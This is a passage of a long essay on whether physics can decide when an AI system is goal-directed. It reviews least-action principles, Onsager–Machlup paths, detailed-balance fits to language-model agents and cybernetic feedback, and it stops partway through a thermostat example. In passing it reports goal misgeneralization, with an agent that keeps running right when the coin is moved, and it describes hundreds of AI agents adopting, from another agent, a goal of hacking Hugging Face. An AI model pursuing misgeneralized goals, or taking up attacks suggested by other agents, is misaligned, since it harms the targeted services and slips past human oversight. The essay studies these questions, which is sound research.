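# Does physics settle when an AI system counts as goal-directed?

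## The question, and what a usable criterion would have to do

A system is goal-directed if how it acts depends on which outcomes its actions bring about. People are goal-directed at least some of the time. Which borderline systems also qualify used to be a question for philosophers and biologists. It has become a practical question because companies now sell AI agents, which are programs that work on a task over many steps in a browser or a code editor and choose each step as they go. An agent that produces working code, a thermostat that brings a room to 20 degrees and a stone that falls to the ground all reach an end state.

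Hardly anyone thinks a stone has a goal, but there is little agreement beyond that. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, puts a thermostat at the low end of a scale of agency that runs through chess engines to humans. On an older view, no software has goals, and the goal belongs to the human operator. Levine accepts this for calculators and compilers but rejects it for AI agents. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) defends the more deflationary view that goal-directedness has no objective measure, only a better or worse fit between a system and the formal model someone uses to describe it.

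Physics seems to offer a way to resolve this dispute. We can measure the heat a machine gives off without first deciding what the machine is for. If goals could be reduced to quantities like heat, whether a system has them would not depend on who is observing it. Physicists and biologists have made several proposals of this kind. To judge them, we first need to know what a good criterion would have to do.

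### Teleology and its reputation

Teleology explains a thing by the end it serves or tends toward. Plato located the ends outside nature, in the plan of a divine craftsman, and Aristotle located them inside living things, as a principle of change that carries an organism toward its adult form. Biologists still say that the heart is for pumping blood, but many are uneasy about talking this way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) gives four reasons for the unease, which the biologist Ernst Mayr listed in 1988. Teleological explanations seem to posit a special life-force, and they seem to let a future outcome cause a present event. Both features conflict with mechanism. They also attribute the work of a mind to things that have none. Other critics add that nobody can test them. The standard cautionary example is "entelechy", which Hans Driesch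 proposed in 1908 to explain what physics supposedly could not explain in living things. Darwin's theory of natural selection removed the need for a designer, though historians still argue over whether it abolished teleology or made it respectable.

### Why it matters whether an AI system has a goal

In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the psychologist William James compared iron filings drawn to a magnet with Romeo drawn to Juliet. With nothing in the way, both move in a straight line. The filings will press forever against a card placed in front of the magnet, whereas Romeo will climb a wall that blocks his way. "With the lover it is the end which is fixed", James wrote, while the path can change without limit.

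People worry about AI systems that have goals because they expect such a system to look for another route when something blocks the first, and the obstacle may be a safeguard. They also expect the goal to keep guiding the system in settings it wasn't trained for. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) contrasts two ways an agent can fail in an unfamiliar setting. It may lose its competence and do nothing useful, or it may stay competent but pursue the wrong goal. The second failure is potentially far worse, because the agent's skill lets it get further toward that goal.

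### Networks, policies and utility functions

The systems in question are neural networks. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights; the largest networks have trillions. It computes its output in layers. A simple layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector, applies a fixed nonlinear function to each coordinate, and passes the result to the next layer.

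To train a network, engineers choose a loss, a number that measures how badly the network is doing. A language model predicts the next fragment of a text, and its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the fragment that actually came next. Gradient descent then nudges the weights in the direction that lowers the loss most steeply:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\nabla L(w)$$

Here $w$ stands for the weights, $L$ for the loss, $\nabla L$ for its slope with respect to each weight, and $\eta$ for a small step size. The computer repeats this step many times, and the engineers freeze the weights when training ends. No one ever writes a goal into the weights by hand. Turning a language model into an agent usually takes a further stage, reinforcement learning, which scores the model's actions with a numerical reward and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring actions more likely.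 Levine warns that the finished agent often does not pursue the reward itself, especially once it leaves the conditions of its training.

A policy is the rule by which a system chooses actions given what it has observed. It is written $\pi(a \mid h)$, the probability of action $a$ after history $h$. Even a rule as simple as "heat on below 20 degrees, off above" is a policy.

A utility function $u$ assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that better satisfy the goal. An expected-utility maximiser follows the policy with the highest probability-weighted average of $u$. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences among gambles satisfy four consistency axioms behaves as if maximising the expectation of some $u$. But the theorem assumes preferences, so it doesn't help us decide which physical systems have them.

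One way to decide comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, whose intentional stance is the strategy of predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. Dung's *Understanding Artificial Agency* builds on this and says that a system has a goal when attributing the goal is useful for predicting, understanding or controlling what the system does. By this definition a chess program has goals, because "it is after the queen" can be a better guide to its play than the code is. A table has none, and neither does a pocket calculator, which has no state that it keeps seeking out or maintaining. Dung adds that the patterns in behaviour are objective, so whether a system has a goal does not depend on the observer.

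The obvious objection is that a useful way of talking about a system proves little about it. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) considers a critic who grants that it helps to speak as if AI systems had beliefs and desires, but insists that they are really just mechanisms. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects more specifically that outward performance can earn a system the label "agent" when the process producing it is nothing like the process in a genuine agent. This second objection is the better argument for bringing in physics, because answering it requires facts about how the system produces its behavior.

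Whether a system counts as goal-directed does not depend on whether it feels anything. Dung defines agency without reference to conscious experience, and *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability, applies "want" to AI agents in a purely behavioural sense. A criterion of goal-directedness can also leave open whether having goals would give a system any moral status.

### Three requirements

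The first requirement for a criterion is *exclusion*, meaning that it must classify some systems as not goal-directed. A marble rolling to the bottom of a bowl is the clearest example of a system it should rule out. The test "it maximises some utility function" excludes nothing. AI Impacts' *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* describes the standard counterexample, a creature that just twitches on the ground. Let $u$ equal 1 if the creature does, in each situation, exactly what it in fact does, and 0 otherwise. The twitching then scores 1, the highest score available, so the creature is a perfect maximiser. The marble passes in the same way, with $u = 1$ for the path it actually takes. One can repair the test by admitting only certain utility functions, such as simple ones, but then the restriction determines which systems are excluded, and it needs its own defence.

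*Measurability* requires that researchers can check the criterion with data they can get from a trained network: its weights, its internal values on a given input, its behaviour in test environments, its training record, and its power use. Entelechy fails this requirement completely, and respectable definitions can fail it too. Xu and Rivera, in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, report that the most rigorous definitions available are hard to compute in real-world settings. The difficulty is the number of possible sequences of moves. An agent with four possible moves at each of thirty steps has $4^{30}$ of them, about a billion billion. In a small maze, there are shortcuts that avoid scoring every sequence, but nobody has a comparable shortcut for an agent that operates on the web and can use any sentence as a move.

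*Prediction* will be the hardest requirement for most proposals to meet. We should be able to tell from a positive verdict which goal the system pursues and what it will do in new situations. Suppose the criterion were that the system reliably achieves what its trainers rewarded. Researchers trained an agent on a video game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent collected the coin very competently. When they moved the coin, the agent kept heading right. "Reach the coin" and "go right" had fitted the training levels equally well, and an agent with either goal would meet the criterion. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) makes the general point that two goals can be indistinguishable by behaviour during training but lead to different behaviour outside it.

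Observing more behaviour helps only up to a point, because actions depend on beliefs as well as goals. Levine gives the example of a drone that sets a pizza down in traffic because its map mislabels a highway as the delivery address. A drone with an accurate map and a malicious goal might do the same. Without further assumptions, we cannot tell the two apart by their behaviour, even in principle.

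Results from small networks suggest that prediction is a reasonable requirement. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, some on one object and others on two in succession. They then put each agent in mazes containing two objects, covering 276 pairings, some with colours or shapes that no agent had met in training, and recorded which object it reached first. A model that gives each object a single score, and uses the difference between two scores to set the odds of choosing one over the other, correctly predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the pairings held back from the fit. Training had not required consistent preferences across objects. Agents trained on two objects often kept a preference for features of the first after training on the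 second, and reversing the order could change the result. These agents navigate eight-by-eight mazes and are very different from language models, but the results show that questions about which goal a system has and what it will do next can have checkable answers.

### Four systems to try a criterion on

The marble ends at the bottom of a smooth bowl wherever on the side it is released, and it comes back if pushed. That already matches much of Dung's description of minimal goal-directedness, which requires a state that the system aims for in many situations and maintains against disturbance. The clause about usefulness excludes the marble, because talk of goals adds nothing to an explanation in terms of gravity and friction. If the side of the bowl is dented, the marble may also settle in the dent instead of reaching the bottom, like the filings behind the card.

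A thermostat corrects its own errors through feedback and copes with open windows and cold nights, but its competence is shallow. Levine imagines connecting its output to an air conditioner instead of a heater. When the room gets cold, the thermostat turns on the air conditioner, which makes the room colder, so the thermostat keeps it running. A system that still succeeded after such rewirings would need some model of what each mechanism does. Reasonable people disagree about whether a thermostat has a goal, so a criterion may classify it either way, provided it gives a reason.

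Many species of bacteria find food by a simple method. They swim in roughly straight runs broken by random changes of direction, and make the runs longer while the food is getting more concentrated. No engineer chose reaching food as their goal, and reaching it helps keep them alive. For these reasons, some authors treat organisms, unlike artefacts, as having purposes of their own.

The fourth system is a language-model agent crossing a grid. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-OSS-20B, a fairly small OpenAI model, a text map and a prompt telling it to reach a goal square, one move at a time. Rotating or reflecting the map did not significantly affect its performance. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent fetched the key, opened the door and reached the goal in every trial, much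 as Romeo gets past the wall. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, the agent still picked up the useless key in 17% of trials, and three quarters of its wasted moves went toward it. It also made more mistakes on larger and more cluttered grids. These mistakes create an ambiguity that doesn't arise with the marble, since an agent may miss the target because it has no goal or because it has one and navigates badly.

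### Which physical thing is "the network"?

It is clear which object "the marble" refers to, but "the network" is ambiguous. It can mean the hardware, which is racks of chips that draw current and give off heat, or the training process, in which gradient descent changes the weights. It can also mean the running computation together with its inputs and outputs. In that case, the model receives text and produces a move, the move changes the map, and the model receives the new map as text.

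The claim that the network tends toward a state of low loss fairly describes training, in which the weights move like a marble rolling downhill on a surface with billions of dimensions. It does not describe the agent on the grid, whose weights are now fixed. The computation that training produces can also have a different goal from the end that training tends toward. In the coin game, training rewarded collecting coins but produced an agent that runs to the right.

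Deciding whether the hardware is goal-directed also doesn't settle whether the agent is. The chips that run the grid agent could run a payroll program an hour later and give off a similar amount of heat. If the heat made the chips goal-directed, they would be goal-directed while running payroll too. An operator could also move the agent to another data centre, and with the same weights and the same text it would keep heading for the same square.

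The running computation can have a goal that appears nowhere in its training. The grid agent, for example, gets its target square from the prompt. In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents adopted the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. According to Levine, that goal came from another AI agent, and no human supplied it. Someone who studied only the chips, or only the training record, would not have found it.

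The three are still causally connected. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the useless key attracts their agent because its training linked keys with progress in games. The detour would then be an effect of training on the running computation. So a physical fact about training may well bear on what the agent does later, but someone has to show how.

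## Least action: paths that seem chosen for their end

The oldest attempt to find ends in modern physics began in 1662, when Pierre de Fermat showed that light passing from one point to another takes the path that needs the least time. Light is slower in water than in air, so the quickest path from a point above a pool to one below the surface usually bends. In *The Principle of Least Action and Teleological Explanation in Physics*, Glick borrows the physicist Richard Feynman's analogy of a lifeguard trying to reach a drowning swimmer quickly. People run faster than they swim, so the quickest route covers more of the distance on sand than a straight line would.

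Put a lamp one metre above the surface and a camera one metre below it, 1.63 metres to the side. If the ray enters the water $x$ metres to the side of the lamp, its travel time is

$$t(x)=\frac{\sqrt{1+x^2}}{v_1}+\frac{\sqrt{1+(1.63-x)^2}}{v_2}$$

where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the speeds of light in air and in water. The time is shortest where the slope of $t$ is zero, which happens when

$$\frac{\sin\alpha}{v_1}=\frac{\sin\beta}{v_2}$$

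This is Snell's law of refraction, where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the angles between the ray and the vertical in air and in water. Light is about 1.33 times faster in air than in water, so a ray that comes in at 45 degrees has $\sin\beta = 0.707/1.33 = 0.532$ and continues at about 32 degrees. That ray travels from the lamp to the camera in 9.96 nanoseconds. A straight line would take 10.02 nanoseconds, and a path that enters the water directly above the camera, which makes the distance in water as short as possible, would take 10.81.

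This is puzzling if we think of the light as starting at the lamp, because at the surface it turns by exactly the angle that gets it to the camera soonest, even though it has not yet reached the camera. Feynman asked, "Does it smell the nearby paths, and check them against each other?"

### The action

Mechanics has a more general principle of the same kind. Let $T$ be a body's kinetic energy, which depends on its speed, and $V$ its potential energy, which depends on its position. The action of a path is the difference between them, added up over the duration of the motion:

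$$S=\int_{t_1}^{t_2}(T-V)\,dt$$

Many paths lead from one place at time $t_1$ to another at time $t_2$, including paths that break the laws of motion. According to Hamilton's principle, a body follows a path for which the action $S$ is stationary, meaning that slight changes to the path leave $S$ the same to first order. Physicists often call this the principle of least action, though in many cases $S$ is not at a minimum.

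For example, suppose a ball is tossed straight up and caught at the same height one second later. For paths of the form $y = a\,t(1-t)$, which peak at a height of $a/4$, the action per kilogram is $(a^2-ga)/6$, where $g = 9.8$ metres per second squared is the acceleration due to gravity. If the ball stayed in the thrower's hand for the whole second, $a$ and the action would both be zero. Rising lowers the action because the ball spends time where $V$ is high, but it also requires speed, which raises $T$ and therefore the action. The action is lowest, at about $-4$, when $a=g/2$ and the ball peaks at 1.23 metres. If the ball went twice as high, the action would be zero again. Newton's laws give the same 1.23-metre peak.

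### Economy and intelligence

Pierre Louis Moreau de Maupertuis announced an early version of the principle in 1744. His action was a different quantity, in effect mass times speed times distance. He believed that nature always keeps it as small as possible, and he took this as evidence for God. Meer explains in *Between Old and New Teleology. Kant on Maupertuis’ Principle of Least Action* that Maupertuis was attacking most of the design arguments of his time. Other writers inferred a designer from the anatomy of animals or the arrangement of the planets. Maupertuis replied that we know too little about what the parts of an animal are for to judge the wisdom behind them. He thought a sound argument had to start from a general law, and he offered his own as the foundation of a new teleology.

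That was a reasonable complaint about the design arguments, but generality is a drawback in a criterion of goal-directedness. If every collision between two bodies serves an end, then iron filings are goal-directed just as Romeo is.

Max Planck was more guarded. He wrote that "the photons which construe a ray of light behave like intelligent beings" (quoted in Science-Education-Research's *photons select the path which will take them most quickly*), which leaves open whether they are intelligent. But he went on to say that theoretical physics had arrived at a form of causality with "an explicitly teleological character". He admired the principle partly for its mathematical form. Observers in relative motion agree on the value of the action, so least action survived Einstein's relativity, which overturned many laws that physicists had thought universal. Stöltzner's *The Principle of Least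 Action as the Logical Empiricist's Shibboleth* (2002) describes a revival of the principle in the two decades around 1900, when physicists used it to give mechanics, electrodynamics, thermodynamics and relativity a common form. The logical empiricists, philosophers who wanted to rid science of metaphysics, said almost nothing about the principle.

### The same path from local causes

We can get the ball's path without mentioning where it ends up. Take the path $x(t)$ that a body actually follows, and shift it to $x(t)+\varepsilon\eta(t)$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number and $\eta$ is any smooth wiggle that is zero at both ends. To first order, the action changes by

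$$\delta S=\varepsilon\int_{t_1}^{t_2}\left(m\dot x\,\dot\eta-V'(x)\,\eta\right)dt=-\varepsilon\int_{t_1}^{t_2}\left(m\ddot x+V'(x)\right)\eta\,dt$$

Dots mean rates of change over time, $V'$ is the slope of the potential energy, and the second form comes from integrating by parts. If the action is stationary, this change must vanish for every wiggle, including one confined to a single instant. So the bracket must be zero at each moment:

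$$m\ddot x=-V'(x)$$

This is Newton's second law. It involves only the body's present position and velocity and the force on it, so a body that obeys it moment by moment traces out a path of stationary action without comparing that path with others. The same steps work for other choices of what to integrate, and physicists call the general result the Euler–Lagrange equation.

Butterfield (2004), in *Between Laws and Models*, regards this as a strong reason to reject final causes in mechanics. The starting positions and velocities, together with the equations, fix the whole trajectory, including the value of the action at the end. Joseph-Louis Lagrange, who built his mechanics around the principle in 1788, had already described it as "a simple and general result of the laws of mechanics". Wolfgang Yourgrau and Stanley Mandelstam held that physicists choose between the two formulations for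 convenience, and dismissed attempts to read more into the principle as "metaphysical daydreams".

Glick objects that if each formulation follows from the other, the mathematics does not show which one explains the motion.

The philosopher Yemima Ben-Menahem has tried to break the tie with quantum theory. In Feynman's version, every path from A to B contributes to the probability of arriving at B. Each path's contribution is proportional to $e^{iS/\hbar}$, which can be pictured as an arrow whose direction depends on the path's action $S$. Planck's constant $\hbar$ is tiny, so for everyday objects a small change of path usually turns the arrow many times, and the arrows of neighbouring paths cancel. They line up only near a path where $S$ is stationary. On this account, the ball takes that path because the other paths' contributions cancel, and Ben-Menahem concludes that nothing teleological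 is left.

Glick isn't persuaded. Any acceptable quantum theory has to agree with classical mechanics about tossed balls, so the agreement doesn't show that one explains the other. The "interference" is also harder to picture than ripples on a pond, because the paths run through an abstract space of possible configurations. Feynman seems to have treated these paths as a calculating device. And a principle can describe something real even if it follows from a deeper one. Glick thinks least action may constrain which laws of motion are possible, much as the conservation of energy does. It would then explain without being a cause or a goal.

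A criterion for goals doesn't depend on whether least action explains anything. Every body that moves under ordinary conservative forces satisfies both formulations, so neither can separate bodies that have goals from bodies that don't. The textbook principle also isn't about reaching an end state. It applies directly to a marble that rolls back and forth forever in a frictionless bowl. Friction brings a real marble to rest, and physicists have to modify the principle to cover friction.

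### Where the endpoint comes from

The appearance of purpose depends heavily on the fixed endpoint. In the pool example, the camera's position went into the calculation at the start. Glick points out that both ends of the path are premises, and that the second need not be special. The question is why the light that went from A to B took this path, not why it went to B.

A lamp sends light in all directions, and most of it never reaches the camera. If we picked another point at the bottom of the pool, we would find a different ray that also takes the least time to reach its endpoint. Likewise, if a gust of wind knocks the ball sideways halfway up, the ball does not steer back toward the thrower's hand. It lands somewhere else, and if an analyst then takes the new landing place as the endpoint, the ball's motion since the gust also has stationary action. James's Romeo is different because an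 obstacle changes his route but not where he is trying to go.

A defender of purpose could say that the goal is a feature of the whole path, not its endpoint. Perhaps light aims to be quick, wherever it ends up. Glick is willing to consider this wider kind of teleology. But a goal is usually a state that is in some way good for the system to reach, so we would need a reason to think that the path is the best one. For Fermat's light, speed is at least a possible reason. It is harder to say why a low value of the action would be good, and bodies do not always follow the path that minimizes it.

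### Often not least

William Rowan Hamilton complained in 1833 that the quantity nature supposedly economises is "often lavishly expended". We can see exactly when this happens in a harmonic oscillator, such as a weight on a spring or a pendulum making small swings. Its potential energy is $\tfrac12 m\omega^2x^2$, and its period is $2\pi/\omega$.

Suppose we follow the oscillator for a time $\tau$ and add to its true path a wiggle $\varepsilon\sin(n\pi t/\tau)$, which has $n$ humps and is zero at both ends. The first-order change in the action vanishes, as it must. What remains is

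$$\Delta S=\frac{m\varepsilon^2\tau}{4}\left(\frac{n^2\pi^2}{\tau^2}-\omega^2\right)$$

If $\tau$ is shorter than half a period, $\pi/\omega$, the bracket is positive for every $n$. Any wiggle is a sum of these, so every change raises the action and the true path has the least. If $\tau$ is longer than half a period, a wiggle with one hump lowers the action, while wiggles with many humps still raise it. The true path is then a saddle point, where the action is a minimum in some directions and a maximum in others. The worked exercise *least action* takes a full period and finds one wiggle that lowers the action, one that leaves it unchanged, and infinitely many that raise it.

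*When action is not least for systems with action-dependent Lagrangians* (2022) notes that in conservative mechanics the action never reaches a true maximum. The formula shows why for the oscillator, since a wiggle with enough humps always raises the action. Glick's remark that a stationary action could be a maximum as easily as a minimum is true of stationary points in general, but not of these systems.

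A pendulum with a period of two seconds minimises its action over 0.9 seconds of its swing but not over 1.1 seconds. The pendulum moves the same way in both cases, so if minimising action were a sign of a goal, whether the pendulum had one would depend on how long an observer timed it. Similarly, an arc of a great circle is the shortest route between two points on a globe only if it covers less than half the circle, though a longer arc still follows a great circle.

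### A least-action path for any drift

There is another kind of action that really is a minimum, and it applies to systems much more like trained networks. Many systems have a regular tendency plus random disturbance. A grain in water drifts under gravity while molecules jostle it, and a network's weights move downhill on the loss while the random choice of training examples shakes them. In one dimension,

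$$\dot x=f(x)+\text{noise}$$

The function $f$ is the drift, the velocity that the system would have at $x$ if nothing disturbed it. With noise, no path is certain, but some are likelier than others. The probability of a path is proportional to $e^{-A}$, where $A$ is the Onsager–Machlup action:

$$A=\int_0^\tau\left[\frac{\left(\dot x-f(x)\right)^2}{4D}+\frac12 f'(x)\right]dt$$

$D$ is the strength of the noise. The first term is large when the path departs from the drift, since only an unlikely run of kicks could produce such a path. The second term is a correction that becomes negligible as the noise gets weaker.

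Suppose we know where the system starts and want the path of least action in weak noise. The squared term cannot be negative, and it is zero when $\dot x=f(x)$, so the least-action path is the one the system would follow without noise. *Path integrals, particular kinds, and strange things* (Friston, Da Costa and colleagues, 2022) reaches the same result in several dimensions, as part of their work on the free energy principle, which describes persisting systems as though they were drawing inferences. The paper says such paths can be interpreted as "the preferred trajectories that characterise a system", where "preferred" can only mean "most probable".

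That argument didn't depend on the choice of $f$. If $f(x)=-x$, the system goes to zero and stays there. If $f(x)=x$, it moves away from zero at an ever greater speed. In two dimensions, a drift of $(-y,x)$ carries it round in circles forever. We could also choose $f$ at random at each point and smooth the result. Every one of these systems follows its path of least action when the noise is weak, because the action is defined as a penalty for departing from whatever the system tends to do. The twitching creature's utility function, "do exactly what I do", works the same way, except that it rewards matching the creature's behaviour instead of penalising departures from it. Following a path of least action therefore can't distinguish goal-directed systems from others.

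A least-action criterion for goal-directedness excludes no neural networks. During training, the drift in the weights is downhill on the loss, and the path of least action is gradient descent without the noise. If an engineer got a sign wrong and the network became steadily worse, its weights would still be following a path of least action, but on the reversed loss landscape. A language model, whether trained or with random weights, gives each text a probability. If we define the action of a text as minus the logarithm of that probability, the text with the least action is the most probable one.

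### Fitting a potential to language-model agents

*Detailed Balance in Large-Language-Model-Driven Agents* (Song, Cao and colleagues, December 2025) makes more promising use of the idea. It sets out to measure the direction in which an agent built on a language model tends to move. The paper treats the agent as a system that jumps between states, where a state is all the information the agent keeps from one step to the next, such as a word or a formula. Each call to the model produces a new state. Running the model many times from state $a$ gives an estimate of the probability $P(a\to b)$ that the agent moves to $b$.

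Their hypothesis is that a potential $V$ lies behind these probabilities: each state has a number, and the agent tends to move toward states with lower numbers. To estimate the potential, they look for the $V$ that minimises

$$\mathcal S[V]=\sum_{a,b}P(a\to b)\,e^{-\left(V(a)-V(b)\right)/2}$$

A transition that lowers the potential adds little to this sum, and one that raises it adds a lot. The best $V$ therefore ranks states in the order that the agent's behaviour violates least.

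Song and colleagues call this a least-action principle, but in mechanics the potential is known and we search among paths, whereas here we know the transitions and search among potentials. The search nearly always succeeds, because a best-fitting $V$ exists whenever the agent can get from any state to any other in some number of steps, however aimless it is. A best fit is therefore not evidence that the agent has goals. The empirical claim is that the fitted potential also accounts for the transition probabilities in detail.

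### Detailed balance

The further claim is that the agents approximately satisfy a condition called detailed balance. A system satisfies it if, in the steady state, each transition happens exactly as often as its reverse. It is easiest to see with three states and the following chances of moving at each step:

| Moves in one direction | Chance | Reverse moves | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 | 0.4 | 2 → 1 | 0.2 |
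| 2 → 3 | 0.3 | 3 → 2 | 0.2 |
| 3 → 1 | 0.1 | 1 → 3 | 0.3 |

If 600 copies of the system start with 100 in state 1, 200 in state 2 and 300 in state 3, then in an average step 40 copies move from state 1 to state 2 and 40 move back. Between states 2 and 3, 60 move each way, and between states 3 and 1, 30 move each way. On average, the number of copies in each state stays constant, and so does the number moving each way between each pair of states.

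We can check for detailed balance without knowing the steady state, by multiplying the chances around the loop. Going 1, 2, 3, 1 gives $0.4\times0.3\times0.1=0.012$. Going the other way gives $0.3\times0.2\times0.2=0.012$ as well. When the products match for every loop, we can assign each state a potential such that

$$\ln\frac{P(a\to b)}{P(b\to a)}=V(a)-V(b)$$

In the example, $V$ is 0 for state 1, $-0.69$ for state 2 and $-1.10$ for state 3. The differences in $V$ around a closed loop must add up to zero, just as a hiker who returns to the starting point has climbed as much as they have descended.

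If the chance of moving from 3 to 1 rises from 0.1 to 0.2, one product doubles to 0.024 and the other stays at 0.012. The system still has a steady state, but it now contains a current. Of every 630 copies, a net 12 per step move from 1 to 2, 12 from 2 to 3, and 12 from 3 back to 1. No potential can describe this exactly, because it would have to fall at every step around the loop and still return to its starting value.

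### What Song and colleagues found

In their first task, the model received a word whose letters add up to 100, counting A as 1 through Z as 26, and had to reply with another such word. WIZARDS and BUZZY both qualify. The researchers ran 20,000 generations with each of GPT-5 Nano, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Claude and Gemini quickly settled on a few words. Claude produced only 5 different valid words in its 20,000 attempts, and Gemini 13. ATTITUDE had the lowest potential for both. Claude went from PERSONAL to ATTITUDE in all 3,500 recorded attempts, but from ATTITUDE to PERSONAL in only 31 of 3,542, which puts PERSONAL about 4.7 units higher in potential. In a separate run, the researchers started each model from 100 different strings, including nonsense like ZZXX, and let it take ten steps. Claude reached ATTITUDE from 89 of them and Gemini from 99.

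GPT-5 Nano produced a wider range of words, 645 in all, which allowed a proper test of the loops. Song and colleagues found 140 triplets of words in which the model had moved between every pair. Around each loop, the log-probabilities added up to the same total in both directions, within the sampling error.

The second agent had a more realistic task. It used several language models and prompts to search for a formula that fits a scientific dataset, and its states were formulas. The researchers recorded 50,228 transitions over 7,484 states and fitted a potential to the transitions. They compared the two sides of the equation for $V(a)-V(b)$ on 1,317 pairs of formulas with transitions in both directions and found a correlation of 0.92.

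Some of that could have come from the fitting, since the researchers tested the potential on the same data they had used to fit it. So they repeated the analysis on data with the destinations scrambled, and on simulated data that obeyed detailed balance exactly. They also built control agents whose states were strings of random digits.

| Agent | Pairs | Correlation | Scrambled | Exact detailed balance |
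|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula fitting | 1,317 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 0.97 |
| Words with letters adding to 100, GPT-5 Nano | 329 | 0.77 | 0.15 | 0.90 |
| Five-letter words starting with S | 240 | 0.58 | 0.17 | 0.88 |
| Numbers with digits adding to 15 | 15 | 0.79 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Words with letter sum divisible by 10 | 7 | 0.84 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| Random strings, GPT-5 Nano | 455 | 0.37 | 0.16 | 0.86 |
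| Random strings, Qwen2.5 | 172 | 0.43 | 0.15 | 0.95 |

The result for formulas is strong, and scrambling removes it completely. The two tasks with 7 and 15 pairs add little. The five-letter words, at 0.58, are not very far above the random strings at 0.43. Still, the controls show that detailed balance is not automatic. An agent can fail this test, which makes it a better test than the bare principle of least action.

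The researchers then looked for an explicit rule for computing the potential from the text of a formula. The best one had 49 adjustable parameters and took account of features such as complexity and correct syntax. Of the 9,769 transitions with a probability above 5%, 69.56% lowered this potential, 25.83% raised it and the rest left it unchanged. Because the rule was fitted to the same database, these percentages measure how well it summarises the agent's behaviour and do not test a prediction, as Brown and Young's score for their maze agents does.

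### A drift is not yet a goal

Song and colleagues suggest that the potential may express "how far the LLM perceives it to be from the goal". They also infer that the models have learned something like a global landscape rather than a collection of rules and strategies. If that were right, one could identify a goal directly from a table of transition counts.

A marble would pass the same test, provided that it was small enough for thermal noise to matter. Take a glass bead a thousandth of a millimetre across, in a bowl-shaped hollow under water. It drifts downhill with $f=-V'$, while the water molecules knock it about. Compare any path of the bead with the same path run backwards. Reversing the path changes the sign of $\dot x$ but not of $f$, so when we subtract one Onsager–Machlup action from the other, nearly everything cancels:

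$$\ln\frac{P(\text{path})}{P(\text{reversed path})}=\frac1D\int f\,\dot x\,dt=\frac{V(\text{start})-V(\text{end})}{D}$$

This is detailed balance, with the height of the hollow as the potential. If someone filmed the bead, divided the hollow into small cells and counted the moves between them, the sums around closed loops would agree to within sampling error, and a least-action fit would recover the shape of the hollow. A bead released high on the side would also move mostly downhill. This is consistent with Song and colleagues' claim that the agents resemble a physical system in equilibrium, but a test that the bead passes can't show that the agents have goals.

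A loaded die also satisfies detailed balance. Each roll is independent of the last, so a 2 followed by a 6 is as common as a 6 followed by a 2. The face that comes up most often has the lowest potential, so on a die that favors six, that face is the six. A language model that ignored the word it was given and produced each qualifying word with a fixed probability would satisfy detailed balance too, and ATTITUDE would have the lowest potential largely because the model produced it most often.

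The potential does measure a direction of drift. If all 600 copies in the three-state example start in state 1, about 240 of them will be in state 2 and 180 in state 3 after one step. Overall, the copies move toward lower potential, and this movement fades as the numbers in the three states approach 100, 200 and 300. Knowing the drift is useful because it shows where an agent will tend to end up, how strongly it is drawn there and whether it is likely to get stuck. The method does very well on measurability because it requires only samples of the agent's output.

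The word game shows that the drift can lead away from the goal. The model was told to produce a word whose letters add to 100. Every valid word meets that instruction equally well, so distance from the goal cannot explain why PERSONAL's potential is 4.7 units above ATTITUDE's. The drift also led toward ATTITUDE, the word from which Claude did worst. Of its 3,542 attempts from there, 3,480 failed because it either repeated the word or gave one with the wrong sum. The mismatch is milder for the formula agent, where Song and colleagues note that formulas with a low potential do not necessarily fit the data better.

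The test can also miss systems that do have a purpose. A night watchman who walks from the gate to the warehouse to the office and back to the gate has a purpose, but he goes around the loop in only one direction, which violates detailed balance. An agent that heads straight for a target and stays there never makes the return trip, so the probability in the denominator is zero and the ratio is undefined. The formula data contain 18,935 pairs with transitions in only one direction. Song and colleagues can check these pairs only against an inequality, which most of the pairs satisfy, and the correlation of 0.92 excludes them.

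Testing whether a goal produces the drift requires changing the goal while keeping the same set of words. The researchers could ask the model for the rarest qualifying word and refit the potential. If ATTITUDE still had the lowest potential, the drift would look like a habit left over from training, similar to the grid agent's detour to pick up a key it had no use for.

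## Feedback, persistence and plasticity

Counting an agent's moves shows where it drifts if nobody interferes. Another way to look for a goal is to push the system off course and see whether it comes back.

This approach grew out of wartime engineering. In the early 1940s the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow were trying to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, that work led to a short essay about purpose, which they wrote with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth. The essay helped to found cybernetics, the study of control in machines and animals.

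### Steering by error

*Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943) calls behaviour teleological if it is controlled by the difference between the system's present state and a final state. Engineers call this negative feedback, because the correction opposes the error. A homing torpedo uses negative feedback, but a clock doesn't, because its hands aren't moving toward any final position. Neither does a gun, which someone can aim at a target but can fire just as well at random. The torpedo's rudder responds to signals that have already arrived, so this definition doesn't require the future to cause the present.

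A thermostat shows how the loop works. Suppose the temperature $T$ of a room changes according to

$$\frac{dT}{dt}=-0.1\,(T-T_{\text{out}})+4u$$

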